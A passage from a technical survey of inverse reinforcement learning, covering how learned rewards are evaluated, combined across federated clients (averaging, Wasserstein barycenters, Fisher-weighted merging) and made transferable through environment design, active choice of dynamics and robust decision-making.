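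The choice of policy to test also matters. Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside the reward, and in the original maze those policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as the true reward's −5.2. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the same learned rewards, the scores fell to −27 and −31. The learned rewards were adequate only in the states the original policies visited. EPIC had indicated this problem. On random behaviour, it put these two rewards at distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward, compared with 0.07 for the reward learned from preferences.

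The direct test and measuring a learned reward's distance from the truth both require the true reward, which is usually known only in simulation, where the researcher wrote it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the makers of a benchmark could train a substitute reward on a large set of human data. A learned reward's distance from the truth is then at most its distance from the substitute plus the substitute's own error, which someone still has to estimate.

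Without a reference, distances can still compare learned rewards with one another. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping similar rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. This is reasonable when the methods make independent mistakes. But two methods that both assume the weak delivery robot has a strong motor will infer from its choices the same excessive dislike of ramps, and the distance between their rewards will be zero.

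## Does averaging separately learned rewards preserve their meaning?

In federated IRL, each agent's owner learns a reward from private records, and a server combines these rewards into one shared reward, usually by averaging. The average can mislead agents even when each separate reward perfectly explains its own agent's behavior, because the rewards may contain different shaping terms and each agent's data may reveal a different part of the true reward.

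### Why agents keep their demonstrations and send rewards

Federated learning began as a way to train models on the photos and typed messages on people's phones without collecting them. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) does this with federated averaging. A server sends the current model to a selection of phones, each phone improves the model on its own data and sends it back, and the server averages the returned models, weighting each by its phone's share of the data. Phones upload slowly and usually take part only while charging on wi-fi, but they have processing power to spare, so the method saves bandwidth by having each phone do a lot of training between uploads.

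Demonstrations are private and large. A household robot's recordings show the inside of someone's home, and a hospital's records describe its patients. In Millard and Baheri's pendulum test, each client (the holder of one private dataset) recorded 50 episodes of up to 200 steps. These contain up to 10,000 state-action pairs, but the reward learned from them has only 64 weights.

McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks for recognising handwritten digits. When the networks had started training from different random parameters, the average performed worse than either network, but when they had started from the same parameters, it performed better than either. They also note that if clients train to completion and the server averages only once, the result can in the worst case be no better than a single client's model, even when all the clients' data come from the same distribution. Averaging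 rewards poses a further difficulty because many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

### Rewards that contain different shaping

Suppose two owners each have a copy of agent A from the two-state example. Each learns a reward that fits A's behaviour perfectly, but one sends the server the true reward r and the other sends the misleading reward r′. The third column of the table below shows the server's average of the two rewards.

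| State and action | r | r′ | Average of r and r′ | Myopic reward from A | Myopic reward from B | Average of the myopic rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.79 |
| 0, move | 0 | 9 | 4.5 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.79 |
| 1, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.34 | −1.24 | −0.79 |
| 1, move | 1 | −9 | −4 | −1.24 | −0.34 | −0.79 |

The averaged reward still fits A, because half of a shaping term under A's dynamics is also a shaping term under them. But B can collect 4.5 at every step by staying in state 0, so it settles there, as it did under r′ alone.

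Adding clients helps only if nearly all of them report the right reward. If r′ has weight w in the average, the shaping that remains is w times the original, and B heads for state 1 only if w is below 5%. The server therefore needs more than 19 clients that report r for each one that reports r′. Since A's behaviour doesn't favour r over r′, there is no reason to expect such a majority. Clients that run the same software may all choose the same shaping, and then averaging removes none of it.

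When the clients have different dynamics, the average may not fit any of them. The last three columns show agents A and B with λ = 1, where each learner returns the myopic reward λ log π(a|s). Each reward reproduces its own agent's behaviour exactly, but their average is the same number everywhere, so both agents would choose actions at random if they planned with it.

The two reports contain both agents' policies, which, together with the dynamics, determine the true reward up to a constant through the equations behind the rank condition. Averaging discards this information. The average also depends on which of the many fitting rewards each learner reports. If A's and B's learners each report the fitting reward with the smallest sum of squares, which is the reward with all its shaping projected out, the average is about 45% of the true reward, up to a constant. This simple scaling occurs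 because A and B are mirror images of each other.

### Rewards learned from partial data

Averaging can also fail when no shaping is involved. Suppose a delivery robot's reward has a weight of 1 on progress towards the dock and −0.5 on closeness to obstacles. In one group of buildings, obstacles line the direct route, so progress and closeness always rise by the same amount. A learner can infer only the sum of the two weights, 0.5, from the robots' choices there. In another group, each gain in progress comes with an equal fall in closeness, so a learner can infer only the difference, 1.5.

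Each learner has to choose among many pairs of weights that fit. A common rule is to prefer small weights, and the local learners of Millard and Baheri include a penalty for this purpose. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is (0.25, 0.25) for the first group and (0.75, −0.75) for the second. If the first group supplies 90% of the data, the server's weighted average is

0.9 × (0.25, 0.25) + 0.1 × (0.75, −0.75) = (0.3, 0.15).

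The obstacle weight is now positive, so a robot with this reward would take detours to get near obstacles. Each local estimate perfectly predicts its own group's behaviour, so checking each client's fit wouldn't reveal the problem. The sign is wrong whenever the first group supplies more than three quarters of the data.

In a joint fit, the two weights must add up to 0.5 and the first must exceed the second by 1.5. Only (1, −0.5) satisfies both conditions, however much data each group supplied. Poor coverage made the first group's estimate of the obstacle weight a guess, and averaging in proportion to the amount of data gave that guess nine times the influence of the other group's evidence.

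### Replacing the average with a Wasserstein barycenter

Earlier federated IRL methods typically took over the averaging step from ordinary federated learning. Millard and Baheri replace it with one that takes account of where each reward is high and low. Their method uses a single round:

1. Each client fits a reward to its own demonstrations by maximum-entropy IRL. The reward is a weighted sum of features that all the clients share.
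2. The server evaluates every client's reward on a common grid of states and actions.
3. The server adds a constant that makes all the values positive, then divides each reward by its total. Each reward becomes a probability distribution, like a pile of sand that is higher where the reward is higher.
4. The server computes the Wasserstein barycenter of these piles.
5. The server finds, by least squares, the feature weights that best reproduce the barycenter.

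The squared Wasserstein distance between two piles is the least cost of reshaping one into the other, when moving a unit of sand a distance d costs d². The barycenter is the pile p that minimises

Σ α_i W²(p, p_i), summed over the clients,

where W is the Wasserstein distance, p_i is client i's pile and α_i is its weight. Exact barycenters are slow to compute, so Millard and Baheri add an entropy term that speeds up the calculation and blurs the result.

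For example, suppose one client puts all its reward at square 2 of a corridor and another puts it all at square 6. The ordinary average puts half the reward at each of those squares, while the barycenter puts all of it at square 4. The barycenter is better if the real goal is at square 4 and both clients misplaced it. But if there are two real goals and each client saw a different one, the barycenter puts the reward where neither goal is.

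The barycenter doesn't remove shaping. If every client reports r′, the piles are identical, their barycenter is the same pile, and B still goes to the wrong state. The barycenter doesn't help with the two myopic rewards either. Swapping the labels of the two actions exchanges A's and B's piles, and so does swapping the labels of the two states. If the weights are equal and the distances treat the labels alike, neither swap can change the blurred barycenter, so it is flat.

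### What the theorem guarantees

According to their abstract, Millard and Baheri prove that the barycenter gives a more faithful reward than parameter averaging. The theorem assumes that client i's reward is within ε_i of the true one, where ε_i is the sum of the absolute errors over all states and actions. The barycenter's error is then at most

(2√2 D Z / (δ √Z_min)) × √(Σ α_i ε_i).

D and δ are the largest and smallest distances between points on the grid. Z is the total of the true reward after adding the constant, and Z_min is the smallest such total among the true and learned rewards.

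The paper gives no error bound for the average, but the triangle inequality shows that the average's error is at most Σ α_i ε_i. When the errors are small, this is far smaller than the barycenter's bound. In the two-state example, suppose the server adds 1 to every reward, neighbouring grid points are one unit apart, and each client's errors sum to 0.01. The bound is then 0.01 for the average and about 1 for the barycenter, which is as large as the true difference between the two states. The barycenter's bound is the smaller of the two only when it exceeds 8Z, where it is uninformative because the barycenter's error can never exceed 2Z. So the theorem doesn't show that barycenters are more accurate than averages, though they may still be in practice.

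The assumption about ε_i is a more basic problem, because local IRL can't guarantee that ε_i is small. For example, r′ explains everything A does, but its errors sum to 20. A second theorem bounds each client's loss of return by 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error in the combined reward. This bound holds for any dynamics, but it is useful only if the combined reward is already accurate.

### What the experiments show

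In Millard and Baheri's main test, the clients navigated grids with different obstacle layouts and different chances of slipping (up to 10%). They measured how often agents reached the goal using each client's own reward, the average of those rewards, or their barycenter. The table shows success rates in per cent, with standard deviations.

| Grid | Clients | Own reward, clients' grids | Average, clients' grids | Barycenter, clients' grids | Average, new grids | Barycenter, new grids |
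|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20×20 | 20 | 73.7 ± 14.0 | 73.5 ± 14.5 | 76.4 ± 13.4 | 75.3 ± 23.0 | 81.4 ± 19.0 |
| 10×10 | 10 | 80.9 ± 13.9 | 81.6 ± 14.2 | 89.1 ± 10.7 | 76.1 ± 8.0 | 80.3 ± 9.9 |
| 5×5 | 3 | 84.2 ± 12.6 | 85.1 ± 11.9 | 90.5 ± 9.8 | 78.4 ± 7.3 | 82.6 ± 8.1 |

The barycenter beat the average in all six comparisons, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Each difference is smaller than the spread of the results, so the fact that the barycenter won every time is better evidence than the size of any one gain. The average was hardly better than the clients' own rewards, and on the largest grid it was slightly worse.

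These grids are a poor test of shaping because the reward had only two features, the distance to the goal and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and almost no shaping term is a weighted sum of those two distances. The errors in the local rewards had other causes, mainly limited data and training.

In another test, Millard and Baheri trained ten clients on 5×5 grids and weakened none, a quarter or half of them by cutting their training short. With no weak clients, the average and the barycenter both succeeded 82.0% of the time on the clients' own grids. With half the clients weak, the average succeeded 80.2% of the time and the barycenter 85.3%. On new grids, the barycenter's lead grew from 1.8 points with no weak clients to 3.5 with half of them weak. Each setting had only three runs, and some of the variation is clearly noise, since both methods did better on the clients' grids with a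 quarter of the clients weak than with none. Still, the pattern suggests that the barycenter's main advantage is that undertrained clients affect it less.

It is less clear which step provides that resistance. The theorem doesn't explain the difference, because its bound and the simple bound for averaging both depend on the weighted average of the clients' errors. The rescaling in step 3 could provide part of the resistance, because it limits the influence of a client whose reward is unusually large. Comparing the barycenter with a plain average of the rescaled rewards would separate the effect of the barycenter from that of rescaling, but Millard and Baheri compare it only with the clients' own rewards and with the average of the original weights.

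The barycenter also gave higher returns than averaging on two standard control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Each task had six clients with slightly different physics. In the pendulum task, for instance, the torque limit rose by 10% of its standard value from one client to the next. Agents this similar can tolerate much of one another's shaping, as A′ did when it used r′.

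Millard and Baheri report that their method, using coarse grids, did noticeably worse than simple averaging on two harder tasks, a lunar lander and a two-link pendulum called Acrobot. The server has to store the distance between every pair of grid points, so doubling the number of points quadruples the memory. Acrobot's grid of 10,125 points already required over 100 million distances. The lander's grid had five values each for horizontal position, height and the two velocities, but only one for tilt, so the server couldn't distinguish an upright lander from one on its side. Millard and Baheri add that where demonstrations are sparse, the combined reward tends to become too smooth.

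### Systems that share a policy

Much of the other work on federated IRL aims at a common policy and doesn't test whether a common reward would transfer. Hassan, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Spectrum Efficiency in 6G Satellite Networks*, trained simulated satellites to allocate radio spectrum and aim their beams. Each satellite learned by adversarial imitation, in which a network was trained to distinguish the demonstrator's decisions from the satellite's, and its output served as the satellite's reward. The server then averaged the parameters of the learned policies. With 10 satellites and 100 users, the method used spectrum about 10% more efficiently than a standard reinforcement learning method and came close to the demonstrator, an optimisation algorithm. Hassan and colleagues tested the policies but did not use the learned reward to train a satellite with different dynamics.

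*Federated Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Smart ICUs with Differential Privacy* (Gong, Cao and colleagues, 2023) combines what several intensive care units learned from their clinicians' decisions into one treatment policy. It uses differential privacy, which adds enough noise during learning that the result depends very little on any one patient. The noise is an extra source of error in the learned policy. If one inferred a shared reward from such policies, the noise would matter most when the units had similar dynamics, as A and A′ do.

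*Federated Reinforcement Learning for Therapeutic Interventions over ICUs with Noisy Labels*, a related paper by the same group (Cao, Zhu and colleagues), reports how much federation reduces accuracy. The group divided the training records from one intensive care database among eight simulated hospitals. Their system chose the same ventilation and sedation as the doctors 91.75% of the time, compared with 93.43% for a method that had all the records in one place. The system imitated doctors well, but agreement with doctors doesn't test the learned reward. The eight hospitals may also have differed less than real hospitals do, because they were parts of one database.

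A policy is also the wrong thing to share when the agents' dynamics differ substantially. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best common policy may then have to be random or change over time, whereas a single agent always has a best policy that is fixed and deterministic. For example, suppose agents A and B must follow the same policy, without a randomness bonus, and each is equally likely to start in either state. Every deterministic policy gives them an average return of 5. The best random policy chooses "stay" in state 1 and "move" about 30% of the time in state 0, and it gives them 6.4. If they share the true reward instead and each plans with its own dynamics, both get 9.5.

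### Fitting one reward without pooling the demonstrations

A joint fit looks for the single reward that best explains all the agents' demonstrations, given each agent's own dynamics. The demonstrations don't have to be collected in one place. The fit maximises a sum with one term per agent, so the gradient of that sum, the direction in which to adjust the reward, is also a sum. McMahan and colleagues point out that if each client sends the gradient for its own data, the weighted average of these gradients is exactly the gradient for all the data together.

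In maximum-entropy IRL, a client's gradient is the difference between its expert's visitation frequencies and those of a simulated agent. The client can compute this locally using its own dynamics. The algorithm of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour sums these differences, so it could run in a federated system and produce the same result.

However, that algorithm needs about 40,000 rounds for two experts and ε̂ = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Robots with a permanent connection could manage that, but devices that take part four times a day would need about 27 years.

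*Recovering Reward Functions from Distributed Expert Demonstrations via Bi-level Maximum-likelihood Optimization* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) presents the most recent federated IRL method, which reduces communication by having clients take several steps between rounds. Each client alternates between improving a policy for the current reward and adjusting the reward to make its own demonstrations more likely. After every five steps, the server averages the clients' reward parameters and Q-values and sends the averages back. Jiang and colleagues prove that repeating this leads to a stationary point of the joint likelihood, where small changes to the reward no longer improve the fit.

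The experiments tested the federated method on five simulated bodies that learn to move, with 200 rounds and demonstrators of different skill. In 12 of 20 settings, it scored higher than every method that learned from each client's data separately. A likelihood-based learner with all the demonstrations in one place was a harder baseline. The federated method did about as well as that learner on a four-legged "ant", and with three clients it scored 7 to 9% lower on a running "cheetah". So fitting a shared reward without pooling the demonstrations can lose little performance, at least when all the clients have the same dynamics, as they did here. These scores measure the learned policies in the original environments and don't test transfer.

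When agents have different dynamics, averaging their Q-values can produce a bad policy even if the reward is right. Under the true reward, and without the randomness bonus, "stay" and "move" in state 0 are worth 8.1 and 9 to A, but 9 and 8.1 to B. Both averages are 8.55. The two actions also tie in state 1, so agents following the averaged values would choose at random in both states. To avoid this, the clients would have to share only the reward. Jiang and colleagues found that leaving out the Q-averaging lowered the scores in the two tasks where they tried it, so each client would probably need to do more of its own planning.

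### How many rounds does averaging need?

Repeated averaging can correct errors left by a single average under some conditions. *Effectiveness of Distributed Gradient Descent with Local Steps for Overparameterized Models* (Zhu, Vardhan and Mazumdar, 2024) analyses linear regression in which each client has too little data to determine the model. In every round, each client makes the smallest change to the server's model that fits its own data, and the server averages the results. The paper proves that the average converges exponentially fast to the smallest model that fits everyone's data.

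In the obstacle example, this process gives (0.3, 0.15) after one round. The obstacle weight turns negative in the fourth round and reaches −0.47 after 30. The process is slow because the second group, which has the missing information, has only a tenth of the weight in the average. If the two groups had equal weight, the error would halve every round.

The same argument works for shaping because the rewards that fit an entropy-regularised agent are the solutions of a set of linear equations. If two clients have equal weight and know their own agents' policies and dynamics exactly, each round multiplies the remaining error, apart from a constant, by at most cos²(θ₂/2), where θ₂ is the second principal angle between their shaping freedoms. For A and B this factor is 0.55, so four rounds remove 90% of the error. For A and A′, removing that much can take about 3,400 rounds. Agents with similar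 dynamics therefore need more communication as well as more demonstrations.

Repeating the averaging doesn't help if each client has enough data to determine its own best fit. Each client then returns that same fit every round, whatever model the server sends, so the average never changes. Zhu and colleagues show that this average generally differs from the pooled fit when the clients' data differ. The difference matters when the data are noisy or the reward model is too simple. Clients can avoid the problem by taking only a few steps per round.

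A single round can be enough if clients also report which parts of the reward their data determine. *FedFisher* (2024) proposes this for ordinary federated learning. Client i sends its parameters W_i and a matrix F_i, an estimate of the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the data constrain the parameters in each direction. The server then solves

(Σ F_i) W = Σ F_i W_i.

In the obstacle example, the first group's matrix gives weight only to the sum of the two numbers, and the second group's only to their difference. The solution is (1, −0.5), even with 90% of the data in the first group. The method also recovers the true reward from A's and B's myopic rewards, which cancelled out when averaged. A's matrix gives zero weight to exactly those changes to the reward that are shaping for A, and B's to those that are shaping for B, so only the usual constant is left undetermined.

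### What the messages reveal

Clients can reveal their demonstrations without sending them to the server. McMahan and colleagues mention a language model based on word counts, whose updates show exactly which words a user typed. A reward with a separate weight for each state and action has the same weakness. A server that knows a robot's dynamics can simulate the agent under the current reward, add the resulting visit frequencies to the robot's gradient, and recover how often the expert visited each room. Sending a finished reward isn't safe either, because a server that knows the dynamics can compute the agent's policy from any reward that fits the demonstrations.

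Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the recordings local does not formally guarantee privacy. They suggest differential privacy or secure aggregation. Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the clients' messages without seeing any single message, which suits the joint fit well because the server needs only the sum of the gradients. The equation in *FedFisher* also uses only sums. But if the server sees an individual matrix, it learns which reward changes are shaping for that client, and this depends on how the client's environment works. Millard and Baheri consider it essential to keep that information private.

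## What can a learner do to obtain a reward that transfers?

Better ways of combining demonstrations, such as the coupled estimator of Hao and colleagues, use more of the information in them but can't add any. If the demonstrations don't determine part of the reward, a learner can ask for new ones that would, or choose carefully among the rewards that still fit. New demonstrations usually help far more if the learner has some control over where the agents act.

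### Experimenting on the demonstrator

The idea of choosing the environments goes back to Amin and Singh's *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). One of their examples is a psychologist who rearranges a maze to find out what a mouse wants. They argue that, apart from harmless rescaling or the addition of a constant, the reward is ambiguous only because the learner has seen the agent in too few environments.

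Their agent always takes a best action, its reward depends only on the state it reaches, and the learner sees its whole policy. A learner that can set up any dynamics it likes proceeds in two stages:

1. Pair up the states, and in each pair let the agent either stay where it is or go to the other state. Its choice shows which of the two is worth more. Repeating this with the winners finds the best state, and repeating it with the losers finds the worst.
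2. In every other state, let the agent choose between staying there for ever and a gamble that ends permanently in the worst state with probability α and in the best with probability 1 − α. Adjust α after each choice to close in on the point where the agent changes its mind.

If the agent's choice switches at α = 0.3, the state's reward lies 70% of the way from the worst to the best. The learner can't get exact rewards from a deterministic agent in a single environment, but it can use a series of environments to locate these switching points as precisely as it wants. It can test all the states at once, so with 100 states it needs about 20 environments to find every reward to within 1% of the range.

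Real experimenters have less control over the environment. A psychologist can add walls to a maze, for example, but can't make one step carry the mouse to the opposite corner. When only a restricted set of environments is available, Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule that chooses the environment that would rule out the largest volume of candidate rewards even if the agent responded in the least informative way. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy.

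They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid where one random square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square was 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random ways of choosing mazes. With random choices, the error also seemed to stop falling, perhaps because typical random mazes provided no further information. Learning from a single maze left an error above 5, even with the best maze and settings they tried.

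In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the human has an unknown reward that stays the same across tasks, such as one for courtesy towards other drivers, and a known reward for each task, such as one for parking the car. The learner can measure the unknown reward by varying the known one. In each state, it lets the human either stay or go to a reference state worth zero, and it adds a known bonus for staying. If the human stays for a bonus of 0.2 but leaves when the bonus is 0.1, the state is worth between −0.2 and −0.1. Each task halves the remaining range for every state at once, so the learner needs only seven tasks to estimate rewards between −1 and 1 to within 0.01, however many states there are.

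Often the learner can't choose the tasks. Amin and colleagues then let it act on the human's behalf, and the human demonstrates the right behaviour only when the learner's policy falls short of the best by more than ε. The learner keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true reward and acts on the reward at its centre. Each mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the learner draws the smallest new ellipsoid around the other half. With d unknown numbers in the reward, it makes at most

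2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

mistakes, whatever tasks come up. On a grid of 100 squares with ε = 0.01, that is about 164,000, so the bound is mainly of theoretical interest. They also show that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes.

This guarantee limits the number of mistakes but does not ensure that the learner identifies the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the learner copies the first demonstration and makes no further mistakes, but it learns nothing more about what the human wants and may make mistakes on a new task.

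### Looking for environments where the current reward fails

A learner doesn't need to resolve uncertainty that would never affect what anyone does. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore choose environments by how much return is at stake. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over rewards and asks for the next demonstration in the environment P that maximises

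min over π of the average, over rewards r, of [J_P(best policy for r; r) − J_P(π; r)].

The bracketed term is the loss of policy π if r is the true reward. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the smallest average loss, then picks the environment where that smallest loss is largest. If the smallest average loss is zero in every available environment, the average reward gives an optimal policy in all of them.

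In one test of environment design, an expert walked to the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava, and the learner could move the obstacles. In a fixed maze, the expert visited the same goal every time, so the learner never found the other two. With environment design, the learner located all three goals and most of the lava after seeing two demonstrations in each of three mazes, whereas three random mazes were not enough.

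For larger problems, they adapt adversarial IRL. The learner fits one state-only reward shared by all environments, plus a separate shaping function for each environment, which can capture shaping that might otherwise end up in the shared reward. The learner chose from 20 variants of each task and received 50 demonstrations in total. The table shows how policies trained on the learned reward performed in ten unseen variants, where 100 is the expert's score and 0 is a random policy's. Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer are simulated bodies that the policies learn to move.

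| Method | Continuous maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment design | 71 ± 2 | 52 ± 4 | 35 ± 13 | 69 ± 12 |
| Random choice of environments | 53 ± 12 | 56 ± 4 | 40 ± 11 | 53 ± 5 |
| One environment | 52 ± 7 | 34 ± 4 | 16 ± 7 | 44 ± 8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 22 ± 0 | −6 ± 1 | −14 ± 1 | 130 ± 1 |

On Hopper and HalfCheetah, learning from several environments helped, but choosing them cleverly added nothing. Choosing them cleverly did seem to help in the maze and on Swimmer, although on Swimmer a copied policy beat every learned reward. In the maze, giving the one-environment learner more demonstrations barely improved its results, as expected if the remaining errors came from shaping.

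The method has no guarantee on how many demonstrations it needs, and it requires a lot of planning. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, the number of policies the learner has to train scales with the number of environments times the square of the number of rounds. With 20 environments and five rounds, that is around 500 policies.

### Measuring how much an environment can reveal

Villin and colleagues supply the missing guarantee for entropy-regularised experts. They measure information by the curvature of the value function, which a single choice can illustrate. Suppose an expert with λ = 1 chooses between two corridors, and the first is worth g more than the second. Apart from a constant, the value of the choice is

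V(g) = log(1 + exp(g)).

The slope of V is p, the probability that the expert takes the first corridor. The curvature of V is p(1 − p), which measures how quickly this probability changes with g. The curvature is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The learner needs to observe about 25 times as many of the expert's choices to estimate g equally well at p = 0.99, because the expert would behave almost identically if g were somewhat larger or smaller.

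In a longer task, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the value function depends on all the weights. Its curvature can differ depending on the direction, meaning the way several weights change together. The value function is linear along a shaping direction, so its curvature there is zero and demonstrations under those dynamics give no information about that part of the reward.

The information from successive demonstrations adds up. The remaining uncertainty about the weights has the shape of an ellipsoid, narrow in directions with a lot of accumulated curvature and wide in the others. For any available dynamics P, the information gain is

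gain(P) = the largest value, over all directions, of (curvature under P) / (curvature accumulated so far).

Gain(P) excludes directions that none of the available dynamics can reveal. Villin and colleagues prove that, once the learner has a reasonable first estimate, its loss under P is at most gain(P) times a constant that doesn't depend on P. The learned reward could therefore do the most harm under the dynamics with the largest gain, which are also where a new demonstration would teach the learner the most.

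The learner can't calculate the gains at the start, because curvature depends on the reward it is trying to find. In the corridor example, a learner that believes g = 0 when the expert actually takes the first corridor 99% of the time would overestimate the information in each choice 25-fold. The method therefore begins with a warm-up:

1. Cycle through all the available dynamics and collect demonstrations under each in turn, until there is enough information in every direction that the set can reveal.
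2. Fit a reward to all the demonstrations so far by minimising the total suboptimality, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do, but ignore the directions that each round's dynamics can't reveal.
3. Use this reward to estimate every gain, collect demonstrations under the dynamics with the largest one, and return to step 2.

Suppose ten robots are available for the endless two-state task, nine copies of A and one copy of B. A's behaviour carries no information along A's own shaping direction, so only B's demonstrations accumulate curvature there. After b batches from B, B's gain is 1/b. For the same reason, each copy of A has a gain of 1/a, where a counts the batches from all nine copies together. Asking the ten robots in turn for 100 rounds gives 90 batches from A and ten from B, so the largest remaining gain is 1/10. After one cycle, B has the larger gain, so the active rule requests batches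 from B until the two gains are equal, then alternates between the two types. After 100 rounds its largest remaining gain is 1/50, which makes the bound on the loss five times smaller than taking turns does with the same number of demonstrations.

### How fast the error falls, and what remains

With n rounds of m demonstrations each, the worst loss over all the available dynamics is at most of the order of

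d* d / (nm),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of independent directions in the reward that the available dynamics reveal between them. The quantity d* compares the noise in the expert's behaviour with the information it carries, and equals λd when the dynamics are deterministic. The loss thus falls in proportion to the total number of demonstrations. It doesn't depend on how many dynamics are available, except through the length of the warm-up.

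If the learner instead takes the dynamics in turn (round-robin), the same analysis gives d* times the number of available dynamics, divided by nm. The active rule has the better guarantee when the available dynamics outnumber the directions to learn. The clearest example is a set with hundreds of nearly identical environments and a few unusual ones.

The result holds if the warm-up takes no more than half the rounds and m isn't too large. A batch of demonstrations in one environment counts as much as the same number spread over more rounds, up to a limit that grows with the square of the task's length. Batching therefore helps when an environment is slow to rebuild. A learner that can't adapt as it goes can choose all the dynamics in advance by calculating the gains as if the reward were zero everywhere.

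For dynamics outside the available set, the bound also includes the bias mentioned earlier. This bias comes from directions that none of the available dynamics reveal, and more demonstrations can't remove it. It grows with the square of the reward weights' maximum size. If all ten robots were copies of A, choosing among them wouldn't help, and the company would have to build a different one.

### Active choice in random worlds and mazes

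Villin and colleagues first tried active choice on the sets of ten random dynamics described earlier. When all pairs in a set were about equally far apart, active choice visited the dynamics about equally often, so it gained little over round-robin. It helped most with "arbitrarily diverse" sets, in which some dynamics were close to one another and others were isolated. The table gives the worst loss on 1,000 unseen dynamics after 100 demonstrations from such a set.

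| Method | Worst-case loss (×100) |
|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning from one fixed dynamics | 20.01 |
| IRL from one fixed dynamics | 24.36 |

The active rule concentrated on dynamics that had a lot in common with the rest of the set and on the single most isolated one. The variant that skips the warm-up did best, although the theorem doesn't cover it. The learner can't compute how long the warm-up should be, so the researchers set it to a third of the budget, which was evidently too long. They suggest that the active rule may cover the missing directions early on even without a warm-up.

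Even the best method's loss here was over four times the 2.86 it had after training on evenly spaced dynamics. Part of the difference may come from the bias that more demonstrations can't remove. Round-robin used demonstrations from ten dynamics but barely beat a policy copied from one.

The second test used sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of unknown value. Without a warm-up, active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. In 100 rounds, round-robin uses each maze once, including many similar ones. Active choice with a warm-up matched the version without one after about 60 demonstrations.

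The active rule often picked mazes in which walls blocked all the goals. Such mazes can be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that they yield no information. Their claim holds for an expert that always takes a best action, since all its actions tie and it can do anything. But an entropy-regularised expert in an open maze without reachable goals chooses evenly among its actions. If one of the ordinary squares were worth more than the others, the expert would drift towards it, so its even choices show that the squares are all worth the same. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and waits there, which reveals much less about the squares it passes. The corridor calculation supports this, because choices near 50% are the most sensitive to small differences in reward.

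Active selection also takes less computation than environment design. It reuses the policies that the learner has already computed to fit the reward, whereas environment design requires solving new planning problems for every available environment in every round. Fitting the reward still requires computing one optimal policy for each of the dynamics used so far.

All these tests used small worlds where the learner could compute everything exactly. The theory assumes that there is a finite set of known dynamics, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner knows the expert's randomness λ. Villin and colleagues suggest using the last layer of a neural network as the features in larger problems, but they haven't tested this. The method also doesn't help when nobody can change the environment. A robotics laboratory can easily vary the weight of an object or the friction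 of a table, but an economist can't order a reform to see how firms respond.

### Guarding against the worst remaining reward

When no more demonstrations are available, the learner has to act on a set of rewards. Most IRL methods pick one of them, more or less arbitrarily, and treat it as the truth. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, start instead from what the learner wants to do. Let L(r,x) be the loss from decision x if r is the true reward. The robust decision minimises

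max L(r,x), taken over all rewards r in the feasible set.

The learner can guarantee that its loss will not exceed this minimum. Lazzati and Metelli call this value the "uninformativeness" of the data for that decision, because it is large when the data leave open something the decision depends on. The same demonstrations may be informative for one purpose but not for another.

Suppose that in the two-state example the learner knows A's policy exactly, has no data from B, and must choose a policy for B. Suppose it also knows that all rewards lie between −1 and 1, because without a limit the worst-case loss would be infinite. The rewards that fit are the true reward plus A's shaping and possibly a constant, where v(0) − v(1) can be anywhere between −0.53 and 1.58. B should head for state 1 if this difference is below 0.5 and for state 0 if it is above. The table shows B's losses without a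 randomness bonus, averaged over the two starting states.

| What B does | Loss under the true reward | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to state 1 and remains there | 0 | 19.4 |
| Goes to state 0 and remains there | 9 | 18.5 |
| Switches state at every step | 4.5 | 9.7 |

The robust policy is close to the last row but slightly more random. Its largest possible loss is about 9.5, the lowest any policy can achieve. This halves the worst-case loss, but under the true reward the policy earns only about half of what B could have earned. For comparison, about 50 choices from each of A and B are usually enough to determine which way B should go.

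The robust decision can be difficult to find, but Lazzati and Metelli's algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles one kind of problem, estimating how much someone prefers one given policy to another. It accepts comparisons between policies or trajectories as well as demonstrations, and each demonstrator may have its own dynamics and declared limit on suboptimality. The algorithm finds the smallest and largest differences in return between the two policies that any feasible reward allows, then reports the midpoint as its estimate and half the range as the largest possible error.

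In the paper's example, a simulated person called Alice values a ball, a square and a triangle on a three-lane road, and the learner has six pieces of feedback from her. Under the feasible rewards, her preference for always steering right over always steering left ranges from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimates 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value was 0.39. A learner that used an arbitrary feasible reward could have been wrong by as much as 1.64. Because the range includes zero, the feedback doesn't settle which policy Alice prefers. Rob-ReL's error bound shows this uncertainty, which would not be visible from a single learned reward.

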